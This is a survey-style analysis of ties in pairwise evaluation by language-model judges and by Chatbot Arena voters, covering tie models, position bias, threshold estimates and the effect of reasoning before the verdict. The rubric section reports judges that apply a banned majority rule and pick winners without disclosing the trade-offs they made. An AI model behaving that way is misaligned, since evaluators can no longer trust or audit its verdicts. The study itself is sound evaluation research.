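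Statisticians have mostly used the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of Thurstone's model that gives each item a positive strength. An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times out of four, because its chance of winning is 3/(3 + 1). Agresti (1992) gives the example of tasters comparing several chardonnays two at a time. The model has no outcome for a taster who likes two wines equally.

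Rao and Kupper added ties to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967, and Davidson proposed another way in 1970. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives both formulas. Rao and Kupper's model multiplies the opponent's strength by a factor κ, which is at least 1. An item of strength a then beats an item of strength b with probability a/(a + κb), and the probability of a tie is whatever remains after both items' chances of winning. Davidson's model gives ties their own weight, ν√(ab), so the probability of a tie is ν√(ab)/(a + b + ν√(ab)).

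Rao and Kupper's version is the threshold model with logistic noise, which has slightly heavier tails than normal noise. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) interprets a tie in this model as a judge being unable to distinguish the competitors. In both models, ties are most likely between items of equal strength, but the models predict different results for the comparisons that still have a winner. The next table shows this difference for items with strengths 3 and 1. The numbers are again only illustrations.

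| Model and tie parameter | Stronger item wins | Tie | Weaker item wins | Decisive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no ties | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Rao and Kupper, κ = 2 | 60% | 26% | 14% | 81% |
| Rao and Kupper, κ = 4 | 43% | 49% | 8% | 85% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 52% | 30% | 17% | 75% |
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 40% | 46% | 13% | 75% |

In Davidson's model, raising the tie rate removes the same proportion of correct and wrong wins, so decisive accuracy stays the same. In Rao and Kupper's model, it removes a larger proportion of the wrong wins, so decisive accuracy rises. An evaluator can test which model fits a judge by encouraging it to declare more ties on pairs with a known quality gap. If the judge's remaining picks become more accurate, it is behaving like a judge with a threshold. If they don't, the extra ties may have little to do with how close the answers seem.

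Both models originally had one tie parameter for all comparisons, which can be too simple. When Ameli and colleagues fitted them to human votes from Chatbot Arena, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs of chatbots reduced these errors by a factor of about 100. Extra parameters always help a model fit its data, but an improvement this large suggests that people's readiness to declare a tie depends on what they are comparing. The same may be true of language models.

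### Tie terms in recent models of judges

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) adopts Davidson's model for language model judges because ties are common in evaluation, and treats it as more natural than counting each tie as half a win. Researchers disagree about what the tie term is a property of.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, treat resolution as a property of the judge. They assume that people and language models respond to the same underlying preference, though features such as length may distort the model's version. A judge declares a tie when the preference falls between two cutoffs on a scale, and humans and models have separate cutoffs. A language model may therefore tie more often than people only because its cutoffs are further apart. Adjusting the scale and cutoffs to a small set of human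 labels improved predictions of human verdicts, even without features to account for the distortion.

*BayesJudge* gives each pair of answers one parameter for preference and another for ambiguity, which accounts for ties, and gives a language model judge only a position bias. This makes sense if some pairs are ambiguous for everyone. But the statistical model has no parameter for a judge's caution, so if one judge is much more cautious than another, some of that caution may look like ambiguity in the answers.

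*OSCAR* (2026) compares several models that describe judges by their sensitivity, meaning how strongly their verdicts respond to differences between the competitors. Most of them count a tie as half a win, and the one that uses Davidson's tie term fixes sensitivity at the same value for every judge. So none of these models estimates both a sensitivity and a tie term for each judge.

Counting ties as half-wins can make a cautious judge look insensitive. In the threshold model with a gap and noise of 1, the better answer earns an average of 0.84 points if the judge never ties, 0.81 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.74 with a threshold of 1. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that the judge had become worse at telling the answers apart, although only its threshold changed.

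A tie term can be useful even when the judge has no tie option. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) had a language model compare cover letters and name the features on which they differed. If the model didn't mention a feature, such as experience with Python, they took this as a sign that the letters were similar in that respect. Because the model mentions some features more readily than others, each feature has its own parameter for this. The resulting formula for the probability that a feature goes unmentioned has the same form as Davidson's formula for the probability of a tie.

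### Margin and decisiveness

Dadkhahi and colleagues use a Davidson-style model to combine several verdicts on the same pair. The judge compares the two answers 4 or 12 times, half of them in each order, and writes new reasoning each time. The method then reduces the votes to a margin, which is how lopsided the votes for a winner are, and a decisiveness, which is how many votes were not ties.

Suppose 12 votes on one pair split 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for a tie, and 12 votes on another pair split 9, 0 and 3. A majority vote picks A both times, and the decisiveness is the same, but A leads by 1 vote on the first pair and by 9 on the second. With the average parameters that the paper reports for Chinese–English translation, the close vote gives A a 48% chance of being better, B 41% and a tie 11%. The lopsided vote gives 82%, 11% and 7%.

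The method then picks the verdict with the smallest expected error, where naming the wrong winner counts as 2 points and confusing a tie with a win counts as 1. It therefore names a winner only if that answer's probability of winning exceeds 50%. It records the close vote as a tie to limit the possible error, although the estimated chance that the answers are equal is only 11%.

The parameters come from a small labelled sample, usually 5% of the data, and they differ greatly between tasks. The baseline weight for ties averaged 0.47 for Chinese–English translation and often reached its upper limit of 1,000 for tests of mathematics, safety and staying on topic. This weight corrects the judge's votes towards the labels, so it doesn't measure the judge's threshold by itself. A high value means that the judge declared far fewer ties than the labels contained.

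On factual questions from RewardBench 2, for example, 53% of the labels were ties, but a majority vote of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts tied on only about 6% of pairs. The labels may overstate the number of true ties, because all pairs of two accepted or two rejected answers were labeled ties, even though two wrong answers can differ in quality. With 12 votes per pair, the method raised accuracy on this task from 42% to 57%.

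On known-gap pairs, which have one accepted and one rejected answer, the majority vote was right 81% of the time and wrong 15% of the time. The calibrated method was right 34% of the time, wrong 3% of the time, and recorded ties on the other 63%. With these rates, the formulas above give a resolution of 0.97 before calibration and 0.72 after it, while the threshold rises from 0.07 to 1.14. These are rough estimates because the gaps surely varied between pairs, but they give no sign that calibration improved resolution. The improvement came from the higher threshold, which raised the share of correct verdicts on pairs labelled as ties from 8% to 75% but turned more than half of the correct picks on known-gap pairs into ties.

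## What high and low tie rates show about a judge

The obvious explanation for frequent ties is that the judge can't tell the answers apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies this reasoning to judges that score each answer separately. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale, so two answers often got the same score, and the paper concludes that such ratings "lack discriminative power".

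Frequent ties are evidence of poor resolution only if three things are true. The answers must differ in quality, because a tie between equal answers is correct. The procedure must not have created the ties. And the judge must not have called ties on pairs where it could usually have picked the better answer.

When a judge scores answers separately, ties often result from the scoring procedure, even if the judge can tell the answers apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could distinguish many of the answers that it had scored equally. To test fairly whether ties show that a judge can't tell answers apart, the judge should directly compare pairs with a known difference in quality, in a setup where it can't call a tie just to avoid choosing.

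### Ties on passages of known relevance

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* comes closest to such a test. In it, four small open models compared passages that a search system might return for a query. Human assessors had already graded the passages for relevance from 0 to 3. For each query, the researchers sorted the passages into best, acceptable (relevant, but below the top grade) and unacceptable (not relevant). They sampled 20 pairs for each combination of two groups.

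The judges had to pick a passage, so every recorded tie came from the swap rule and none from caution. The table gives the results for queries from 2019. Its last column counts the two orders separately, so each tie adds one correct verdict and one wrong one.

| Judge | Correct wins | Contradiction ties | Wrong wins | Decisive accuracy | Correct single verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
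| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% | 73.6% |

The judges tied on nearly a third of the easiest pairs, which compared a best passage with an unacceptable one, and more often on harder pairs, such as best against acceptable. The judges, prompt and tie rule stayed the same, so this increase is good evidence that ties become more common as the quality gap shrinks. The researchers conclude that the models rarely prefer a bad passage to a good one, but often "fail to perceive the quality gap".

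The same four models also did badly when they graded passages one at a time, where swapping can't create errors, which is independent evidence that they have poor resolution. On the 2019 queries, they gave 47–62% of passages a higher grade than the human assessors had. Their agreement with the assessors, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.11–0.22.

The tie rate in this setup also gives a minimum error rate. One passage in each pair is better and the judge must choose, so when its two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, exactly one is wrong. Qwen's tie rate of 45.4% therefore means that at least 22.7% of its single verdicts were wrong. A low tie rate doesn't mean few errors, because a judge that picks the worse passage both times doesn't produce a tie.

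### What the tie rate can't rank

Tie rates didn't measure resolution among these four judges. Their tie rates differ by more than 13 percentage points, but all four were right in 72–74% of their single verdicts. Llama had the lowest tie rate and the most wrong wins, while Qwen had the highest tie rate and the fewest wrong wins. Agreement with the human grades doesn't follow the tie rate either. Qwen had the highest kappa and Gemma the lowest, though their tie rates are less than two points apart.

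This pattern could arise because judges behave differently when they are unsure. Suppose two judges each recognise the better passage in half of the pairs and see no difference in the other half. One picks the first passage whenever it sees no difference, so it gets 50% correct wins, 50% ties and no wrong wins. The other guesses at random, so half of its uncertain pairs end in ties and the rest split evenly between correct and wrong wins. It gets 62.5% correct wins, 25% ties and 12.5% wrong wins.

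These invented judges recognise the better passage equally often, and both are right in 75% of their single verdicts, but one ties twice as often as the other. Qwen's results look much like those of the judge that falls back on position, while Llama's are closer to those of the judge that guesses.

The published rates also allow a check for position bias. For independent verdicts without such a bias, the earlier formula gives a contradiction rate of 2p(1 − p). The correct-win rate is p² and the wrong-win rate (1 − p)², so the tie rate is twice the square root of their product. With a mixture of easy and hard pairs, the tie rate can be lower than this but not higher:

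tie rate ≤ 2√(correct-win rate × wrong-win rate)

Qwen's tie rate is 45%, far above its limit of 28%, and Gemma's is 44%, above its limit of 35%. Random errors can't account for that many ties, so the order of the passages must have affected both judges' verdicts. Mistral and Llama stay below their limits of 42% and 49%. They may still have a position bias, but random errors could account for their ties.

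Feng and colleagues found that position mostly decides the verdict when a judge detects little difference, so many of Qwen's ties probably mark pairs on which it had only a weak preference. But a strong position bias can also override a real preference, and the tie rate doesn't show how often that happened.

The judges' confidence can't show whether they noticed a difference between tied passages, because they were almost always confident. On about 75% of the tied pairs, they gave the passage they picked a probability above 95% in both orders, although the two picks conflicted. In the log-odds model described earlier, the position bias on such a pair must be at least 2.9 and must exceed the preference. A torn judge would give probabilities near 50%, but these judges were highly confident even when they were wrong. On the 2019 pairs with a winner, their average confidence was 97–98% when they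 were right and 95–98% when they were wrong.

Some contradictory verdicts would occur even if the order of the answers were never swapped. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers to 80 prompts ten times each with the order fixed. One judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the prompts, and the other did so on 76–82%. An evaluator who runs each order once will record some of this variation as ties. Repeating the original order a few times shows how much variation to expect.

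It is also unclear how closely contradictions correspond to equal quality. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had language models compare pairs of web applications that experts had already judged. Swapping the order of the applications changed the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 on 10–17% of pairs. Among these pairs, expert-labelled ties were no more common than wins or losses, and Li and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't just a product of ambiguity.

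That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the experts called only 109 of the 654 pairs ties, so ties could be over-represented among the changed verdicts and still be outnumbered by wins. Brocai and Becker sorted their pairs by the size of the gap, which makes their evidence that reversals are much more common on close pairs stronger.

### How often people see no winner

The passage study could treat every tie as an error because assessors had graded the passages. Ordinary chat data have no such grades, and people often decline to pick a winner too.

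Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either answer, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted nearly 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of them and "both are bad" another 17.0%, so more than a third of the comparisons had no winner. A language model that called ties on 20% of such pairs would tie about as often as people do.

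How often people vote for a tie may partly reflect how closely matched the two chatbots are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined 34 pairs of chatbots, each pair with at least 200 votes for a winner. Tie rates tended to be lower when the margin between the chatbots was larger (correlation −0.575). The median tie rate was higher for pairs in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of the votes for a winner, but that median is rough because only about six pairs were that close.

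Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a tie reflects the question more than it reflects whether the chatbots are equally good. A weak chatbot may match a strong one when the question is easy or has only one correct answer. For example, two chatbots asked for the capital of France will probably tie, but we learn little from that about which is better at writing software.

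Tang and colleagues tested this on three collections of votes, one each for text, search and images, in which 30–40% of comparisons were draws. Rating systems such as Elo, which was designed for chess, treat a draw as a sign that two players are equal and move their ratings closer together. The team ran four such systems with and without updating the ratings after draws, and measured how well the ratings predicted the next vote, including draws. Ignoring draws in the updates improved accuracy by 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the system. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

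The improvement was small. With Elo ratings, for example, accuracy on the search data rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. This suggests that the usual way of updating ratings after a draw slightly reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show that draws contain no information about the chatbots.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions that scored 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. The most subjective questions had fewer draws than average. The gap between the chatbots' ratings made little difference. Even among the 10% of comparisons with the largest gaps, draws were only 4–11% less likely.

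This result and the strong correlation among the 34 pairs can both be true. The correlation used averages over hundreds of questions for each pair of chatbots, which cancels out most of the variation between questions. Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes, where that variation remains. The 34 pairs also included some very unequal ones. In the median pair, the stronger chatbot won about 82% of the decided votes.

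The definition of a tie may matter too. The share of draws in Tang and colleagues' data matches the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes in Chen and colleagues' count, so the draws probably include both kinds of vote. Two chatbots can both fail a question even when one is much better than the other, so including "both are bad" votes would weaken any link between draws and how close the chatbots are in ability.

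Whether a tie is correct depends on how much the two answers differ in quality, so a tie on a particular question can be correct even when one chatbot is stronger overall. For example, a judge may often declare ties on easy factual questions because both chatbots got them right.

### Ties that come from a stricter standard

People who see the same difference can still disagree about whether it is large enough to justify picking a winner. Before building their benchmark, Li and colleagues had two experts compare 100 pairs of web applications without detailed criteria. The experts agreed on 65% of pairs when ties counted as verdicts, but on 91.3% when ties were left out. They mostly disagreed about whether to pick a winner at all, and seldom picked opposite ones.

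Li and colleagues then wrote a checklist of requirements for each of 50 pairs and had two annotators use it. Agreement rose to 92.0% with ties counted and 95.5% without them. The checklist may have helped people notice differences as well as agree on a standard. But agreement on winners was already high, so the checklist mainly affected ties.

Standards can also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes that compared fixed versions of chatbots. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed about the same. Across fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

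Harder questions don't seem to explain the increase, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English questions. Among returning voters, it was 1.90 points a month. Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to please as they got used to better chatbots.

From January to August 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of decided votes had no trend, so voters didn't become worse at recognising it. "Both are bad" votes, however, rose by 1.91 points a month. Counting every vote without a winner as a tie would therefore give a steadily rising tie rate, which could be misread as voters losing their ability to tell the chatbots apart.

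Chen and colleagues describe a voter who chooses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below an acceptance threshold. This threshold applies to the quality of the answers, while the tie threshold in the previous section applies to the difference between them. A voter with high standards may reject both answers while clearly seeing that one is better. The default prompt for language model judges has only one tie option, so a tie could mean that the answers are close in quality or that both are bad.

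### Few ties and many reversals

A judge that rarely ties may be willing to pick a winner on weak evidence. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 5,103 votes from Search Arena, where people compare chatbots that can search the web. People called a tie in 20.5% of these comparisons and called both answers bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25%.

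The researchers compared this judge with a method that counts facts. GPT-4.1 first listed the facts that a good answer should contain, about 12.5 per question on average, and then checked whether each answer fully supported, partly supported or omitted each fact. The answer with the higher score won, but scores within 0.07 of each other counted as a tie.

GPT-4.1 as a direct judge picked the opposite winner to the human voter more often than fact counting did (1,102 times against 817), but it also picked the same winner more often (2,298 times against 1,862). The table gives these counts as shares of the roughly 3,475 comparisons in which the voter named a winner.

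| Method | Same winner | Tie | Opposite winner | Agreement when it named a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 comparing directly | 66.1% | 2.2% | 31.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4.1 counting facts | 53.6% | 22.9% | 23.5% | 69.5% |

Direct comparison had about a tenth as many ties as fact counting, but it was no more reliable when it named a winner. It had more reversals mostly because it named a winner more often. It named about 720 more winners, which added a net 436 matches and 285 reversals. The extra choices were therefore right about 60% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

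The formulas from the previous section lead to a similar conclusion. With the voters' choices as labels, the estimated resolution d/s is 0.45 for direct comparison and 0.41 for fact counting, and the estimated threshold t/s is 0.03 and 0.32, respectively. These estimates are rough because the gaps between answers vary and each label is a single vote. But they suggest that the two methods could tell the answers apart about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they named a winner.

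The researchers in effect chose both thresholds. They set the cutoff of 0.07 so that fact counting would produce each of the three outcomes about equally often on comparisons that people called ties. The prompt for direct comparison told GPT-4.1 to declare a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Few pairs of long answers meet that condition, so the instructions partly explain the low tie rate.

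The direct judge also picked a winner in about nine out of ten of the roughly 1,630 comparisons where the voter saw a tie or two bad answers. It called about 140 of them ties (its total ties minus the few on comparisons where the voter picked a winner). Some of the winners it picked in this group may reflect real differences that the voter missed or didn't care about.

Not every reversal is an error, either. One user's entire query was "Potatoes". One answer covered their history and nutritional value, and the other covered varieties and cooking methods. The user preferred the second, while the first ranked higher by fact counting, but a different user could easily have voted the other way.

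*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes another warning sign, the pairwise–pointwise gap, in which a judge's direct comparisons look decisive but its average scores for the two answers barely differ. The gap doesn't prove the comparisons are unfounded, since GPT-5 was usually right when it compared answers it had scored equally. Only labels can show whether decisive verdicts reflect finer discrimination or a tendency to pick a winner.

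### Winners where the criteria don't decide

A judge can see every difference between two answers and still have no basis for choosing. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. The criteria reward naming two options, mentioning cost, choosing one option and being brief, but they don't specify which matters most. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another.

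Pan and colleagues tested how judges handle such conflicts by giving six open models the results of five pass-or-fail criteria instead of the answers. An answer won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The judge had to report equality if the results were identical and "underdetermined" if each answer was better on at least one criterion. The prompt banned majority voting and weighting the criteria.

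All six models correctly judged all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, however, they named winners that the rule didn't support, at rates from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. Poor resolution can't explain these errors, because the models received the differences directly and judged all the other pairs correctly. Because GLM-4-9B didn't follow the rule, it rarely withheld a verdict on conflicts.

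Pan and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers. GLM-4-9B picked the same position both times on 766 of the 1,345 conflicts (57%). The swap rule would record these as ties, which is the right result, but only because of position bias. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and every one favoured the answer that was better on more criteria. The judges behaved as if they were applying the majority rule that the prompt had banned.

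Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in this artificial setting. Three models with reasoning turned on named only 2 unsupported winners in 9,720 judgments on conflicts. Pan and colleagues also showed the full text of the answers to a stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner in 400 judgments on conflicting pairs. When the prompt didn't specify how to weigh the criteria, it named a winner in 176 of 400 (44%), although its notes recorded a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 verdicts, it didn't state what trade-off it had made.

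The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Choosing a winner without a rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person who asks which answer is better overall may want the judge to weigh the criteria sensibly. Pan and colleagues object mainly to judges that do this without disclosing it, since the evaluator can't tell which verdicts follow from the criteria and which depend on the judge's own priorities.

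An explicit rule doesn't help if the judge misses the conflict. On 23 pairs from a set of human preferences, four human raters had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments under the explicit rule. Each time, its own assessment of the criteria favoured one answer without any conflict, so it followed the rule but disagreed with the raters about the answers.

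Similar behaviour appears on questions that divide people. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions without a consensus answer, including moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific questions and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in several roles. The models could call a matter debatable when answering the questions themselves, and could declare a tie when judging two short arguments for opposite sides.

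All five models were less neutral as pairwise judges than when they answered the questions themselves. But the two tasks aren't equivalent, because the judge's prompt asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one argument can be better than another even if the question has no settled answer. When the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o became extremely neutral as a judge, which suggests that it had been responding to differences between the arguments.

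Radharapu and colleagues also had two models debate each question over three rounds before a third model judged the result. They varied which models debated and which one judged. The tie rate depended mostly on the judge and changed little with the debaters, whether large or small.

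## How reasoning before the verdict changes ties

Having a judge reason before it gives a verdict lowers the number of equal-score ties in most tests, although many of the verdicts that replace them are wrong. Contradiction ties became slightly more common when ordinary models wrote a short explanation first, but much rarer with a model trained to reason at length.

### What "chain-of-thought" can mean

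Researchers use "chain-of-thought" for several practices. Often the prompt only asks for a short explanation before the verdict. On the earlier question about arranging seven numbers in a circle, a judge given such a prompt might praise both solutions for placing the 7 correctly and never check the final count.

Zheng and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt requires more of the judge, which must first solve the question itself. If the judge gets 56, it will recognize that the solution ending in 8 is wrong, but if it makes the same counting mistake, it will prefer the wrong solution because that solution matches its own answer.

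Reasoning models need no such instruction because their developers train them to reason at length before they answer. They may solve the question, check each answer and correct themselves. In some of these models the user can switch the reasoning off, which allows a clean comparison of the same model with and without it.

Results for one way of reasoning before the verdict don't automatically apply to the others, because three sentences of explanation give a judge far less opportunity to find a mistake than several pages of working.

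### Equal-score ties with a short explanation

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of ties. Each judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a short explanation. A pair was an equal-score tie if both answers had the same most likely score. Every pair had a known better answer, so every tie was an error.

An explanation before the verdict lowered the tie rate in all four comparisons. On RewardBench, the rate fell from 17% to 13% for GPT-4o and from 35% to 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. On MT-Bench, it fell from 21% to 13% for GPT-4o and from 45% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B.

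Accuracy followed a different pattern. With ties counted as half right, GPT-4o gained a little over one point on each benchmark. Llama rose from 71.9% to 74.9% on MT-Bench but fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on RewardBench. It lost four points on RewardBench's mathematics and programming questions, where reasoning might seem most useful.

We can work out what replaced the ties, because this accuracy is the correct-win rate plus half the tie rate. For Llama on MT-Bench without an explanation, subtracting half the 45% tie rate from the 71.9% accuracy gives 49.4% correct wins, which leaves 5.6% wrong wins. The table shows the results of the same calculation for every case. Its RewardBench rows are approximate because that benchmark's accuracy gives four categories equal weight, whatever their size.

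| Judge and benchmark | Explanation | Correct wins | Ties | Wrong wins | Decisive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | No | 75.5% | 17% | 7.5% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | Yes | 78.6% | 13% | 8.4% | 90% |
| Llama, RewardBench | No | 54.7% | 35% | 10.3% | 84% |
| Llama, RewardBench | Yes | 56.1% | 27% | 16.9% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | No | 70.0% | 21% | 9.0% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Yes | 75.4% | 13% | 11.6% | 87% |
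| Llama, MT-Bench | No | 49.4% | 45% | 5.6% | 90% |
| Llama, MT-Bench | Yes | 62.4% | 25% | 12.6% | 83% |

Wrong wins rose and decisive accuracy fell in every case. For Llama on RewardBench, the explanation reduced ties by eight points, adding about one point of correct wins and nearly seven of wrong wins. On MT-Bench, it reduced ties by twenty points, adding thirteen points of correct wins and seven of wrong wins. When a tie counts as half a correct win, breaking ties raises accuracy only if the judge gets more than half of them right, so Llama's accuracy fell on RewardBench and rose on MT-Bench.

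The threshold model's formulas can separate the two possible causes. GPT-4o's estimated resolution hardly changed, from 1.07 to 1.09 on RewardBench and from 0.93 to 0.94 on MT-Bench. Llama's fell from 0.69 to 0.56 and from 0.79 to 0.73. The estimated threshold fell in all four cases, most for Llama on MT-Bench, from 0.80 to 0.41. These estimates are rough because the quality gaps vary and equal scores come partly from rounding. Still, they suggest that the explanation led both judges to pick a winner on smaller differences, without improving their ability to identify the better answer.

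### Why one line of reasoning removes ties

Wang and colleagues think that writing an explanation narrows the judge's probability distribution over scores. Before the explanation, the model spreads its probability over several scores. The explanation then commits the model to one line of reasoning, and by the end one score has nearly all the probability.

On RewardBench, reasoning before the verdict reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale, and of Llama's from 0.8 to 0.5. The spread also shrank for both models on MT-Bench and when they compared the answers directly.

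Narrowing alone doesn't explain why ties become rarer, since two narrow distributions can still peak at the same score. As an invented example of one way ties could become rarer, suppose a judge that gives no explanation has these score probabilities for two answers.

| Score | Worse answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40% | 15% |
| 8 | 45% | 45% |
| 9 | 15% | 40% |

The most likely score is 8 for both answers, so the pair ties. The average scores are 7.75 and 8.25, so an evaluator who uses the averages picks the better answer.

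Now suppose the judge explains each score first, and each explanation leads to a firm 7, 8 or 9 with the same probabilities as before. The better answer wins 52% of the time, the worse answer wins 16%, and the pair ties 32%. The explanations add no information about either answer, but they remove two-thirds of the ties. Averaging the probabilities no longer helps much, because after the explanation nearly all the probability is on one score.

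In the actual experiment, the model always chose its most likely next word, so the same answer would normally get the same explanation. But small differences between two answers could still make their explanations diverge.

If this account is right, averaging should be less accurate on tied pairs when the judge explains its reasoning before the verdict. This happened in three of four comparisons. On tied RewardBench pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 60% for Llama. On tied MT-Bench pairs, it fell from 71% to 65% for Llama and stayed at 62% for GPT-4o.

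Averaging also changes which prompt looks better. The explanation had helped Llama on MT-Bench when the evaluator used the most likely score. With averages, Llama was more accurate without the explanation on both benchmarks, by 79.3% to 72.7% on RewardBench and 81.5% to 78.7% on MT-Bench. Much of the explanation's benefit on MT-Bench therefore came from breaking ties that averaging would have broken more accurately. For GPT-4o, the two prompts differed by less than a point. Across all four judges in the study and both ways of collecting scores, averages did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

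The lost spread held some information about human disagreement, since it tended to be larger on the MT-Bench pairs where several humans had voted and disagreed. The correlation was weak (0.24 for GPT-4o's separate scores without an explanation, 0.21 with one).

The example assumes that scores would vary as much across different explanations as they did under the original probabilities. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) offers a way to check this, because it had GPT-4o score each answer five times. It measured how well the repeated scores agreed and how closely their average tracked human scores, but it didn't count ties.

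When the prompt included scoring criteria and a reference answer, reasoning made almost no difference, which fits the example. Agreement between repeats was 0.908 with reasoning and 0.912 without, and the correlation with human scores was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without. When the prompt had neither, reasoning raised agreement from 0.833 to 0.896 and the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487, so it must have resolved some uncertainty. Reasoning in writing seems to help a judge when it has to work out for itself what a good answer looks like.

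Averaging scores over several explanations also helps. With criteria and a reference, the average of five reasoned scores correlated with human scores at 0.666, compared with 0.635 for a single score from the model's most likely wording. Several explanations together show some of the spread in the model's scores that a single explanation leaves out.

### A finer scale works better after an explanation

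Moving from a nine-point to a 99-point scale lowered both judges' tie rates when they gave an explanation, but had mixed effects when they did not.

| Judge and benchmark | No explanation, 9 points | No explanation, 99 points | Explanation, 9 points | Explanation, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 17% | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| Llama, RewardBench | 35% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 21% | 22% | 13% | 8% |
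| Llama, MT-Bench | 45% | 26% | 25% | 14% |

The explanation also improved accuracy in all four comparisons on the finer scale. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.8% as ties fell from 22% to 8%. By the same calculation as before, correct wins rose by about twelve points and wrong wins by less than two, a much better tradeoff than on the nine-point scale.

Part of the improvement comes from a weak starting point, since GPT-4o without an explanation was about two points less accurate on the 99-point scale than on the nine-point one. It tends to give scores that are multiples of 5, so its probabilities have several separate peaks. A small change can then move the most likely score from 80 to 85, or give two different answers the same most likely score.

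The evaluator can reduce ties without asking for an explanation by rounding the average score to a whole number, though this requires the model's probabilities. On RewardBench with the 99-point scale, this cut ties to 3% for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama, with accuracies of 86.5% and 78.5%. Taking the most likely score after an explanation left more ties and gave accuracies of 86.1% and 73.4%.

### When explanations add ties

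*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of short stories, found the opposite effect, with more equal-score ties when the judge reasoned first. Judges scored 60 pairs of stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and authenticity, for a total of 300 comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B, with ten scored examples in its prompt, tied on 53 comparisons when it gave scores directly and on 76 when it reasoned first.

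Authenticity accounts for the entire increase, with ties rising from 17 of 60 pairs to 52. On the other four qualities together, ties fell from 36 to 24, in line with the results from RewardBench and MT-Bench. Reasoning apparently led Llama to give nearly every story the same score for authenticity.

It's hard to say whether those ties were mistakes. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model and the other from an ordinary one. Seven human readers, who had to pick one story from each pair, called the reasoning model's story more authentic 52% of the time, and they rarely agreed with each other more than chance would predict. When Llama judged without reasoning first, it preferred the reasoning model's story in all 43 pairs that it didn't tie. The extra ties may therefore be closer to the readers' opinions than the wins they replaced. On an older set of stories with human ratings,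 though, Llama's authenticity scores correlated less with the ratings when it reasoned first (0.50) than when it didn't (0.56).

### Direct comparison and severe position bias

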